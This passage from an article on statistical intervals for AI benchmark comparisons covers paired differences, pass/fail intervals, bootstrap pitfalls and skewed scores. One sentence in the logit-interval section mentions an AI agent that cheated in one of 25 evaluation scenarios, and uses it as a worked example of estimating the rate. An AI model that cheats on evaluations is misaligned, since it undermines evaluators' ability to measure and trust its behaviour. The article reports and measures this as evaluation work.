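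Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem, because every new task brings two scores and one more constant. Halkiewicz (2026) derives the size of the error in *Variance Estimation for Saturated Fixed-Effect Specifications*, for large samples in which all observations have about the same leverage. If $\rho$ is the ratio of constants to observations, the HC0 variance estimate is too small by a factor of $1-\rho$ and the HC3 estimate is too large by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$. HC1 and HC2 are right when the errors have equal variances. With one constant per task, $\rho$ is one half, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of about 17% with HC0 and below 1% with HC3.

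A related mistake was common in economics. In *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019) studied experiments that match units such as villages in pairs and give a programme to one village in each pair. Researchers usually interview many people per village, include a constant for each pair in the regression and use clustered standard errors, which allow for related outcomes within a group. Of the nine paired experiments in the survey, eight clustered by village and none by pair. When paired villages contribute equal numbers of people, clustering by village gives exactly half the variance of clustering by pair. When De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar repeated 372 published regressions with pair constants, this time clustering by pair, the number of effects significant at the 5% level fell from 162 to 109.

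The software's usual correction for the number of coefficients roughly doubles the variance when each village has one observation, which hides the mistake, but it has almost no effect when each village has many. Repeating runs can cause the same problem in an AI evaluation. Five runs per system and task produce 100 scores, but the regression still has 11 coefficients, so the correction is 100/89 instead of 20/9. If the run averages equalled the scores in the ten-task table, clustering by each combination of system and task would give a standard error of 4.3 instead of 6.0. Clustering by task avoids this, but taking differences first is simpler and depends less on the software's settings.

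### Repeated runs at the same task

Suppose each system attempts every task three times and gets the same score on that task each time. Pairing the runs gives 30 differences, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of 3.3 points and a t-interval from 6.2 to 19.8. The original t-interval, from -0.6 to 26.6, included zero. The narrower interval is wrong because the extra runs show that both systems are consistent but add no information about other tasks.

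The remedy is to average each system's runs on each task, subtract one system's average from the other's, and calculate a t-interval from the $n$ differences. Miller recommends averaging first and calls a standard error pooled over all answers "inconsistent", meaning it doesn't approach the right value even with very many questions.

Pooling the differences gives the wrong standard error, whether an evaluator wants to compare the systems on the wider population of tasks or only on the tasks tested. In the earlier illustration, with ten tasks and five runs per system on each, the standard error was 5.1 points for the wider population and 1.6 points for those ten tasks. Treating the 50 differences as 50 tasks would give about 2.6 points, which is too small for the wider population and too large for the ten tasks.

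Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, found a similar problem in tests of text classifiers where several texts had the same author. The intervals were accurate only after adjustments to both the effective number of observations and the degrees of freedom. Averaging within tasks makes both adjustments, because ten task averages count as ten observations and leave nine degrees of freedom.

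The two systems don't need the same number of runs. If the budget covers ten runs of A per task but only three of B, the evaluator can still subtract B's average from A's on each task. If the number of runs also varies from task to task, the differences have unequal variances, but the ordinary standard error accounts for that.

Let $\rho$ now stand for $T/(T+R)$ in the earlier notation, which is the share of a single-run difference's variance that extra runs can't reduce. With $K$ runs per system and task, the standard error shrinks to this fraction of its single-run value:

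$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

Data scientists at the job site Indeed used this formula in 2026 when they compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. For Gemma 3 12B on mathematics questions, $\rho$ was 0.89, and five runs narrowed the interval by only 3% compared with one run. For Qwen 3 8B, $\rho$ was 0.02, and five runs narrowed the interval by 54%. For systems A and B in the illustration, $\rho$ is 0.65, so five runs reduce the standard error by 15%. An evaluator can estimate roughly how much extra runs would help from a few runs on a pilot set.

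Indeed also simulated several bootstrap methods with 200 inputs and five runs each. Resampling inputs while keeping all runs of an input together gave 95.2% coverage. Adding a second stage that resampled the runs raised coverage to 98.9% and made the intervals about 30% wider, because the averages already include random variation between runs and the second stage adds most of it again. In Anglin's results, however, the two-stage method was more accurate when each person had written a moderate number of texts, though too conservative when each had written only a few. A plausible explanation is that the single-stage bootstrap understates the variance when there are few groups, and the extra variance from the second stage happens to compensate. With ten tasks, a t-interval on the averages corrects the width more directly.

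The score being averaged must also match how the model will be used. If a system answers correctly in 70% of its runs, the majority answer of three independent runs is correct about 78% of the time. Indeed's intervals for majority answers from five runs almost never contained the accuracy of a single run. Those intervals estimate the accuracy of majority voting, so they are appropriate only for a product that takes a vote.

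### An interval for exactly these tasks

When the question concerns only a fixed list of tasks, the only source of chance is the luck of the runs. Call one system's runs at one task a cell. Ten tasks and two systems make 20 cells. If cell $c$ has $K_c$ independent runs with sample variance $s_c^2$, it contributes this much to the variance of the score gap:

$$v_c = \frac{s_c^2}{n^2 K_c}$$

The variance of the gap is the sum of these contributions over all cells. Pairing does not reduce the variance here, because task difficulty is no longer a source of error and the two systems' runs are independent.

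For the multiplier, Satterthwaite's method works as it does for two groups, with a term for every cell:

$$\text{degrees of freedom} = \frac{\left(\sum_c v_c\right)^2}{\sum_c v_c^2/(K_c - 1)}$$

With three runs in each of 20 cells and the same run variance in every cell, the formula gives $(20v)^2/(20v^2/2)$, or 40 degrees of freedom. Suppose again that runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the averages equal the scores in the ten-task table. The standard error is then 2.1 points, the multiplier is 2.02, and the interval for the gap runs from 8.8 to 17.2 points. System A is clearly better on these ten tasks, although the t-interval for tasks in general still includes zero.

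Variance is rarely spread so evenly in agent evaluations. On many tasks an agent gets the same score every time, while on a few it finishes in some runs and crashes early in others. If only four of the 20 cells vary, and all four by the same amount, there are 8 degrees of freedom. If a single cell supplies nearly all the variance, the degrees of freedom are close to 2 and the multiplier rises to about 4.3. Extra runs then help most in that cell, since more runs elsewhere would barely change the interval.

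Three runs give only a very rough estimate of each cell's variance, which also distorts the degrees of freedom. When the true variances are all equal and the scores are normal, putting the sample variances into the formula typically gives about 21 degrees of freedom instead of 40. This raises the multiplier only from 2.02 to 2.08, so the interval is slightly too wide. An interval that is too narrow is a worse error, and it can occur when a cell's three scores are identical, because the cell's estimated variance is then zero even if a fourth run would have come out differently. A cell with one run provides no estimate of its variance.

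### What a random draw of tasks would supply

The interval for the wider population, unlike the one for a fixed list, assumes that the tasks were drawn at random. If an evaluator draws them at random from a pool, their average gap is an unbiased estimate of the average gap across the whole pool, and the spread of the gaps indicates how much the result would change with another draw. A hand-picked list guarantees neither. If an evaluator collects tasks that an earlier version of system B failed, the list is probably unfavourable to B, and a longer list chosen in the same way would have the same bias. Its standard error would be smaller, so the interval would narrow around the wrong value. Hand-picking can also distort the spread. Ten variations on one idea give gaps that are too similar, so their spread understates the uncertainty, while the spread in a list chosen to cover every kind of task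 may overstate the uncertainty of its average.

Trials rarely have random samples either. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar found that researchers had drawn the units from a larger population in only one of nine paired experiments. The others used volunteers or convenient locations. By Neyman's argument, random assignment still justifies an interval for the average effect on the participants. That argument doesn't apply when both systems attempt every task, because no task is randomly assigned to a system, and if the tasks are also hand-picked, only the runs are random.

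For curated test sets, Indeed suggests a more modest reading, in which the interval measures how sensitive the result is to the particular tasks chosen. The t-interval from -0.6 to 26.6 would then mean that replacing some of the ten tasks with similar ones could easily change the gap by several points, and could perhaps remove it. This sensitivity is useful to know even if no larger population of tasks exists.

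Evaluators can often get the stronger interpretation with little extra work. A company with 40 suitable bugs in its records can list them all and draw ten at random before either system has seen them. The interval then applies to all 40 bugs. It can also be slightly narrower, because drawing a quarter of the pool reduces the variance from the choice of tasks by a quarter. In the illustration with runs that scatter by 8 points, the standard error would fall from 6.0 to 5.5.

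### Where Welch's method still applies

Welch's method remains the right choice when no score of one system is linked to a score of the other, as when the systems have separate task lists. If the lists overlap, the shared tasks may be more informative than all the rest combined. When the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.75 across shared tasks, ten such tasks give about the same standard error as 40 separate tasks for each system.

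Runs at a single task are unpaired, because run 1 of system A doesn't correspond to any particular run of system B. Five runs by one system and three by the other are therefore two independent groups of unequal size. Satterthwaite's formula for a fixed list of tasks reduces to Welch's formula when the list has one task.

Often both systems attempted the same tasks, but the report gives only their means and standard errors. Readers must then treat the means as independent, which gives the standard error of 12.0 for A and B. This approach usually overstates the standard error. If the report also prints the correlation $\rho$ between the scores, as Miller recommends, readers can subtract $2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B$ from the unpaired variance to get the paired variance, where $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ are the published standard errors.

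A reader who doesn't know the correlation can try plausible values. Anthropic's range of 0.3 to 0.7 would give a standard error of 10.0 points at a correlation of 0.3 and 6.6 points at 0.7. This rough estimate can't replace the per-task scores.

### Trials of people working with AI

Welch's method also suits experiments in which some people work with AI and others without it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested what students remembered of code they had submitted, comparing 29 who had AI assistance with 26 who had none. The average quiz scores were 0.41 with AI and 0.53 without it. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.010. It used 53.0 degrees of freedom, as the ordinary two-group formula would, because the groups were similar in size and spread. From the published means and standard deviations, the Welch interval for the difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.21.

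Pass/fail outcomes call for other methods. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with or without language models. All were given the same five laboratory tasks, but each person belonged to only one group, so the results could not be paired. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.79 between the two success rates and used Koopman's score method, which is designed for ratios of proportions, to calculate an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. They used Fisher's exact test for the p-value.

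The METR trial with 16 programmers used HC3 standard errors and a multiplier of 1.96 for its confidence interval. Becker and colleagues regressed the logarithm of completion time on access to AI and the programmer's own forecast of how long the task would take without it. Adjusting for the forecast achieves part of what pairing would, because it removes some of the variation in difficulty between tasks. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, so the adjustment would remove roughly a third of the variance.

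Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. In Lijo's re-analysis, the slowdown is 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average compared. It is 34% without adjusting for the slightly harder tasks that chance had assigned to the AI group. These choices matter far more than the choice between HC2 and HC3, because with 246 tasks and three coefficients, the average leverage is about 1% and the two standard errors should differ by less than 1%.

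This trial had only 16 programmers. Becker and colleagues argue that they don't need to cluster by programmer, because they randomised individual tasks and the programmers were not a random sample. Clustering gave similar intervals, and a bootstrap that resampled programmers and then tasks gave somewhat wider ones. Generalising to other programmers leaves at most 15 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is at least 2.13 instead of 1.96.

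METR (2026) reported a second study, in which programmers who had also taken part in the first needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by late 2025, and that the gain could be much larger among the programmers and tasks missing from the study because of selection. A larger standard error or multiplier would widen both intervals, but it could not correct the estimates for those missing programmers and tasks.

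## Tests on pass/fail and graded scores

The t-interval for paired differences has its full 95% coverage when the differences are normal, but evaluation scores rarely are. Many benchmarks record only a pass or a fail, and graders often rate answers from 1 to 5. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pass/fail scores to test intervals, and Arawjo's simulations also covered ratings and continuous scores between 0 and 1. The paired t-interval did well on most graded scores. For pass/fail scores, an interval built on the ordinary standard error can fail badly, and a larger multiplier helps little.

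### The pass rate of one system

Suppose that system C passes all 20 tasks of an evaluation and system D passes 17. For a system that passes $k$ of $n$ tasks, the pass rate is $\hat p = k/n$ and the usual standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For system C the standard error is zero, so the normal margin gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 passes don't prove that C never fails. For system D the interval runs from 69% to 101%, which is above the maximum possible score. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in published results from a 20-question test in which language models spell out words by calling a separate tool for each letter.

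To test how often the intervals contained the true pass rate, they drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they simulated 200 evaluations at each of the four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and computed intervals at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. Intervals based on the normal margin contained the true rate less often than their nominal level at every size. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

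Arawjo used twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, and intervals with the normal margin contained the true pass rate 69% of the time with 15 tasks and 91% with 100. Replacing 1.96 with a t value raised coverage with 15 tasks only to 72%. A system with a true pass rate of 2% fails all 15 tasks in 74% of evaluations. The standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% with any multiplier.

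Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. Instead of estimating one standard error from the data, it tests each possible pass rate $p$ with the standard error that $p$ itself implies, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The interval consists of every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for the two ends gives:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

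Since $z^2$ is about 4, the interval's centre is the pass rate the system would have after about four extra tasks, half of them passed. The interval is 84% to 100% for system C and 64% to 95% for system D.

In Arawjo's simulations, Wilson's interval contained the true pass rate 95.6% of the time with 15 tasks, and its coverage fell to 90.8% at the worst combination of pass rate and sample size. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but was 10% wider on average. Evaluators have little reason to use any interval other than Wilson's for a single pass rate.

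### The Bayesian alternative

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. Their Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all pass rates as equally plausible. After $k$ passes in $n$ tasks, the pass rate has a beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For system C, the interval is 83.9% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's.

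The Bayesian interval had close to its nominal coverage at every sample size in their main simulation because they drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When the two match, a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value in 95% of cases on average, however few tasks there are. The same holds for their main simulations of two systems, so these results mostly confirm that the software works.

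The additional simulations are a fairer test because they use true rates drawn from other distributions, such as one concentrated around 83%, or fixed at values such as 95%. In these simulations, the Bayesian intervals were often too wide with few tasks, but their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal margin.

At Arawjo's fixed pass rates, a Bayesian interval of this type covered the true rate 94.9% of the time on average, but only 81.0% in the worst case. Coverage can fall about this low when, for example, a system with a true pass rate of 98% is tested on ten tasks. It fails at least one task in 18% of evaluations, and a single failure brings the upper end of the Bayesian interval just below 98%, so coverage is 82%. The Wilson interval's upper end after one failure is 98.2%, just high enough to include the true rate.

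### Two systems with separate tasks

When two systems attempt different tasks, the normal margin for the gap between their pass rates combines the two standard errors. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this margin's coverage was far too low with few tasks. For their Bayesian interval, they draw 2,000 pass rates from each system's beta distribution, subtract them in pairs and take percentiles of the differences. The share of positive differences also estimates the probability that the first system is better, given uniform priors.

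In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues test t-intervals on the same comparison. The t-intervals had better coverage than the normal margin, but the researchers reject them because they are wider than 1 when there are few tasks. They argue that an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true value, so "the t-based intervals are clearly not useful". The wording of this argument is the same in the March 2025 draft and the version published at the ICML conference.

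The argument would be right for a single pass rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, but a gap between two pass rates can lie anywhere from -1 to 1. An interval from 0 to 1 misses the gap whenever the second system is better. Only an interval with a width of 2, or 200 percentage points, is certain to contain it. The table gives typical widths in percentage points for two systems that each pass half of all tasks, the case in which the intervals are widest.

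| Tasks per system | Normal margin | t-interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 227 |
| 10 | 88 | 94 |
| 30 | 51 | 52 |
| 100 | 28 | 28 |

With three tasks per system the objection holds, since the t-interval is wider than the whole range of possible gaps. With ten, it is 94 points wide, which is less than half that range and only 7% wider than the normal margin. That is still very wide, but ten pass/fail results per system contain little information, and a narrower interval from the same standard error would understate the uncertainty.

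The appendix also raises a stronger objection, that the t-distribution assumes the sample variance is independent of the sample mean. With pass/fail scores, the mean determines the variance, which is zero when a system passes or fails every task. If two systems have true pass rates of 95% and 90%, both pass all ten of their tasks in 21% of evaluations. The t-interval then runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true gap of 5 points.

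Robert Newcombe's 1998 interval for separate groups avoids this collapse by combining two Wilson intervals. Write $l$ and $u$ for the lower and upper ends of each system's Wilson interval. The ends of Newcombe's interval are:

$$\text{lower: } (\hat p_C-\hat p_D) - \sqrt{(\hat p_C-l_C)^2+(u_D-\hat p_D)^2}$$

$$\text{upper: } (\hat p_C-\hat p_D) + \sqrt{(u_C-\hat p_C)^2+(\hat p_D-l_D)^2}$$

If C and D had attempted separate sets of 20 tasks, the interval for their 15-point gap would run from -4 to 36 points. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that this method is better than the normal margin, but they did not test it, saying it is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. Arawjo's study validates intervals for a difference only when both systems attempt the same tasks, so it doesn't cover this case. Neither study tests Welch's interval on separate groups of ratings or continuous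 scores.

### Two systems with the same pass/fail tasks

When C and D attempt the same 20 tasks, each paired difference is 1, 0 or -1. Let $n_C$ be the number of tasks that only C passes and $n_D$ the number that only D passes. The gap is $(n_C-n_D)/n$. Tasks that both pass or both fail contribute nothing to it, and matter only because they show how rare disagreement is. The squared differences add up to $n_C+n_D$, so the ordinary standard error is:

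$$\sqrt{\frac{n_C+n_D-(n_C-n_D)^2/n}{n(n-1)}}$$

The standard error is zero when both systems get the same result on every task, or when one passes every task and the other fails every task. The interval then has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated such comparisons by drawing a pair of correlated, normally distributed numbers for each task and counting a pass when a system's number was above zero. In the final version of the paper, the correlations were mostly positive and averaged one third. With few tasks, the normal margin and the bootstrap both fell well short of their nominal coverage. The paired normal margin did about as well as the Bayesian interval when the two true pass rates were equal, but it did worse than the Bayesian interval as the gap between the rates grew.

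An interval from 0 to 0 explains this pattern, because it contains the true gap only if that gap is zero. It also explains why, in Arawjo's tests, the paired t-test wrongly found a difference only 2.8% of the time on average when applied to passes and fails from equally good systems. The ordinary standard error is therefore less risky for deciding whether a gap exists than for estimating its size.

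Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed a simple repair in 2012. It adds two imaginary tasks, one that only C passes and one that only D passes:

$$\tilde p_C = \frac{n_C+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde p_D = \frac{n_D+1}{n+2}$$

$$(\tilde p_C-\tilde p_D) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_C+\tilde p_D-(\tilde p_C-\tilde p_D)^2}{n+2}}$$

C passed all 20 tasks and D passed 17, so they disagreed on three tasks, all in C's favour. The adjusted shares are 4/22 and 1/22, a difference of 13.6 points. The square root is 0.097, so the interval is 13.6 plus or minus 19.1, or -5.5 to 32.7 points. The next table compares this type of interval with the ordinary t-interval for other numbers of disagreements among 20 tasks.

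| Only C passes | Only D passes | Gap | Ordinary t-interval | Bonett-Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | -12.6 to 12.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | -5.5 to 15.5 | -10.8 to 19.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | -2.1 to 32.1 | -5.5 to 32.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 0.8 to 39.2 | -2.3 to 38.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 4.2 to 45.8 | 1.2 to 44.3 |

The two methods give different results when there are four disagreements. If C and D were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either, and all four would favour the same system one time in eight. That is weak evidence of a difference, yet the t-interval excludes zero. Arawjo recommends pairing the Bonett-Price interval with McNemar's mid-p test, which also treats each disagreement as a coin flip but counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its p-value is 0.06 for four disagreements in one direction and 0.03 for five, so it agrees with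 the Bonett-Price interval in these cases.

Arawjo's simulations of paired passes and fails include some very lopsided cases, such as one where system B alone passes 52% of the tasks and system A passes none. The results below cover all scenarios and sample sizes. Each cell is one combination of scenario and sample size, with 300 simulated evaluations. The widths are in percentage points.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst cell | Average width |
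|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 19 |
| May-Johnson without a floor | 81.7% | 3.0% | 18 |
| May-Johnson with a floor | 96.2% | 80.0% | 21 |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 27 |
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26 |

The May-Johnson interval dates from 1997. The version without a floor apparently uses the ordinary standard error, with no safeguard against a width of zero. Its results are close to those of the bootstrap, which has the same weakness. Such an interval can easily produce a cell with 3% coverage. For example, if one system passes every task the other passes plus another 0.2% of all tasks, the two get the same result on every task in 97% of 15-task evaluations. The interval then runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true gap of 0.2 percentage points.

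Coverage counts every miss equally, even one too small to matter, such as 0.2 points. Arawjo also reports a penalty equal to 40 times the average distance between a missed value and the nearer end of the interval. This penalty implies that the May-Johnson intervals without a floor that missed the true gap did so by about 2 points on average. The figures of 81.7% and 3% therefore make the errors sound larger than they usually are. A zero-width interval is still misleading, because it implies that the gap is known exactly.

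Bonett-Price intervals, by contrast, are wider than necessary in small evaluations. Their coverage was 99.2% with 15 tasks and 96.7% with 100. They excluded zero for only 20% of the real gaps in the simulations, compared with 24% for the paired Bayesian interval.

The Bayesian method draws 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation from the prior. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed counts of joint passes, joint fails and disagreements, then computes the interval from the weighted differences in pass rate. Arawjo found that the method gets worse beyond about 125 tasks, probably because few of the 10,000 combinations fit so much data.

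Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price, partly because its worst cell has better coverage. With 300 evaluations per cell, a coverage estimate near 90% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference between 91.7% and 89.0% is weak evidence. Both methods greatly improve on the ordinary standard error, and Bonett-Price is easier to check by hand.

### Ratings and continuous scores

Arawjo's scenarios for continuous scores range from symmetrical distributions to ones where 70% of the scores are zero. In some of the scenarios for ratings from 1 to 5, the ratings pile up at one end of the scale or split between the two ends. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the paired gap.

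| Scores | Method | Average | 15 tasks | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | t-interval | 94.9% | 94.9% | 86.7% |
| Continuous | Logit t-interval | 95.0% | 95.1% | 86.7% |
| Continuous | Percentile bootstrap | 93.4% | 91.7% | 82.3% |
| Ratings | t-interval | 94.7% | 94.2% | 74.0% |
| Ratings | Logit t-interval | 95.0% | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| Ratings | Percentile bootstrap | 93.2% | 91.3% | 70.3% |

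The t-interval's average coverage is excellent, but it fails in some scenarios. Among hundreds of cells with 300 evaluations each, a method with exactly 95% coverage everywhere would have a worst cell of about 91% by chance. The t-interval's worst cells, at 86.7% and 74.0%, are too low for chance to explain. The likely cause for ratings is the same as for passes and fails. Two similar systems often get the same rating on nearly every task, which leaves few differences from which to estimate a variance.

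The design also favours the t-interval, because in most scenarios both systems' scores have the same shape apart from a shift, which makes their differences roughly symmetrical. Arawjo also checked the intervals on real benchmark results, repeatedly drawing small samples from large sets of published and newly generated scores and treating the average over each full set as the truth. On continuous scores, the paired t-interval's coverage was 93.7% with 15 tasks and 94.4% with 30, slightly below its coverage in the simulations. Arawjo did not run this check for ratings, having found too few large benchmarks that use them.

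The t-interval does much worse for a single system's mean than for the gap between two systems. With 15 continuous scores, it contained the true mean only 87.9% of the time, and only 37.6% in the worst cell. One system's scores can be strongly skewed, but subtracting another system's similar scores removes much of the skewness. A chart with a separate t-interval around each system's mean may therefore be less reliable than one interval for the gap.

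The logit t-interval corrects much of this for bounded scores. In its usual form, the analyst rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and applies the logit, which stretches the scale near both ends. For a mean $m$ with standard error $SE$, the interval on the stretched scale is:

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} \pm t\,\frac{SE}{m(1-m)}$$

The analyst then converts both ends back to the original scale, so neither can fall outside the possible range. For single means of 15 continuous scores, this version contained the true mean 95.4% of the time in Arawjo's simulations. It needs a separate rule when all scores are identical, and Arawjo uses the Clopper-Pearson interval.

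In the earlier example of an agent that cheated in only one of 25 scenarios, the ordinary t-interval ran from -0.9% to 2.5%. The logit version runs from 0.1% to 6.1%. It contains no negative rates, which are impossible, and its higher upper end allows for the possibility that the evaluators left out other scenarios in which the agent would cheat.

For a paired gap, the logit transformation usually changes the interval little, because most gaps are near the middle of their possible range. The 13-point gap between systems A and B is on a scale from -100 to 100, so it becomes 0.565 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its logit interval is -0.8 to 26.3 points, and its ordinary t-interval is -0.6 to 26.6. For paired ratings, Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval with a prior that keeps the estimated variance away from zero. This interval was about 6% narrower than the logit interval, and its average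 coverage was 95.2%.

### The bootstrap with few tasks

Analysts often choose the bootstrap for scores that aren't normal, because it doesn't assume any particular distribution. But it can only resample the observed scores, so if a system passes all 20 tasks, every resample also contains 20 passes and the interval again has no width.

In Arawjo's simulations of paired pass/fail scores, percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true gap 63% of the time with 15 tasks and only 89% with 100. Coverage was higher on real benchmark results, at 83% with 15 tasks and 95.5% with 100, because those results contain fewer extreme cases. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap did not reliably help. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles for skewness, averaged 73% coverage on paired pass/fail scores. A smooth bootstrap, which adds random noise to the resampled scores,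 covered about 96% on paired ratings and continuous scores but only 82% on pass/fail scores.

Arawjo also ran a small language model with eight different prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, then drew 20 tickets at a time to imitate a small evaluation. The percentile bootstrap's intervals for the gaps between prompts contained the gap measured on all 120 tickets 88% of the time, compared with 82% for the bias-corrected bootstrap.

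The bootstrap is most tempting for scores with no simple standard error, such as F1, which combines the share of relevant items that a system finds with the share of its results that are relevant. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were also too narrow. Anglin proposes adding one or two imaginary observations to each category of right and wrong answers before resampling, much as Bonett and Price add two imaginary tasks. Anglin reports that this improved accuracy in simulations.

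### Turning the ten graded tasks into passes and fails

An evaluator could also convert the scores of systems A and B into passes and fails. With a pass mark of 50, A passes six of the ten tasks and B passes five. Only A passes tasks 1 and 6, and only B passes task 2, so the systems disagree on three tasks and their pass rates differ by 10 percentage points.

| Scores | Method | Gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
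| Graded | t-interval | 13 | -0.6 to 26.6 |
| Pass/fail | t-interval | 10 | -31 to 51 |
| Pass/fail | Bonett-Price | 10 | -28 to 45 |

The Bonett-Price interval is more than 2.5 times as wide as the interval for the graded scores. Pass/fail scoring removes A's 28-point lead on task 8, where both systems pass, and turns B's 12-point lead on task 2 into the largest possible gap, because only B passes. The two intervals estimate different quantities, so a buyer who can only use work that passes still needs the gap in pass rates. But if partial credit reflects real differences in quality, the graded scores give far more information from the same ten tasks.

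There is little evidence on how these intervals perform with so few tasks. Arawjo's breakdown of paired gaps by sample size starts at 15 tasks, and Bowyer and colleagues simulated ten tasks only with pass/fail scores. Arawjo reports one result for ten pass/fail tasks. When several equally good systems were compared, Bonett-Price intervals widened to cover all the gaps at once did so in 99.6% of samples. Neither study reports coverage for the paired t-interval on ten graded tasks.

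## Heavy-tailed and lopsided differences

When scores run from 0 to 100, one task can move the mean of ten scores by at most ten points. Money earned, running time, cost and speed-up have no such limit, so one task can outweigh all the others together. The paired t-interval can then fail badly, usually because the differences have a longer tail on one side than on the other, and rarely because of long tails alone.

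### Scores on which a few tasks decide the mean

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, scores systems by the money they would have earned. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has over 1,400 tasks worth more than $1 million in total, an average of roughly $700 each, but single tasks pay up to $32,000. If an evaluator drew 20 tasks at random and one was a $32,000 job, that job would usually be worth more than the other 19 combined.

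Speed-ups are just as uneven. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports how much faster an AI system made the code for 209 small computing problems. The median speed-up was 3.78 times and the largest was 1,062 times. The largest alone adds 5.1 to the arithmetic mean, which is more than the median. About nine in ten random samples of 20 problems would leave it out, and any sample that included it would have an arithmetic mean of at least 53.

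Repeated runs on the same task can differ by similar factors. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) ran one agent 20 times on the same problem. Across the runs, it used four algorithms, and its results ranged from half to 100 times the baseline's speed. The number of tokens, the units of text that determine the price of a run, varied less.

Readers can't tell from an average alone how much it depends on a few tasks. *ForgeKernel* (2026) lists the speed-up for each of 53 operators and 26 kernels, including the slowdowns, so anyone can remove the largest value and recompute the average.

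### Long tails and lopsided tails

Suppose the paired differences have long, symmetric tails. If a sample contains no extreme value, its mean is still close to the true gap, because the missing extremes would have cancelled on average. If it does contain one, the mean may be far off, but the standard deviation is also large, which widens the interval. In both cases, the t-interval contains the true gap in most samples.

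With one long tail, the samples without an extreme value become dangerous. The true mean includes the contribution of the rare large values, so a sample without them has a mean that is too low. Its standard deviation is also too low, and the interval is narrow exactly when it needs to be wide. The link between the two errors has a simple form:

$$\text{Cov}(\bar d, s^2) = \frac{\mu_3}{n}$$

Here $\mu_3$ is the average cubed deviation of a difference from the true mean. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the right.

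Müller (2020) simulated both situations in *A More Robust t-Test*. The table shows how often a 5% t-test rejected the true mean, which is also how often the 95% t-interval missed it.

| Distribution | 50 observations | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (long, symmetric tails) | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Log-normal (right tail) | 10.0% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
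| Pareto (longer right tail) | 13.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 95% narrow normal, 5% log-normal | 18.8% | 15.4% | 9.6% |

The symmetric distribution in the second row has such long tails that its kurtosis is infinite, yet the t-interval covers slightly more than 95%. A 2005 theorem by Bakirov and Székely, which Müller cites, explains why. The 5% t-test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for any mixture of normal distributions that share a centre and differ in spread. The same limit therefore holds for paired differences that are normal but vary far more on some tasks than on others, even if a few tasks supply most of the variance.

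A formula separates the two effects. The skewness $\gamma$ is $\mu_3$ divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The excess kurtosis $\kappa$ is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, minus 3. Both are zero for normal data. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, adapts Peter Hall's 1988 calculations to the t-interval. For a nominal 95% interval, with $\varphi$ the normal density:

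$$\text{coverage} - 95\% \;\approx\; \frac{2\,\varphi(1.96)}{n}\left(0.14\,\kappa - 2.12\,\gamma^2\right) \;\approx\; \frac{1.6\,\kappa - 24.7\,\gamma^2}{n}\ \text{percentage points}$$

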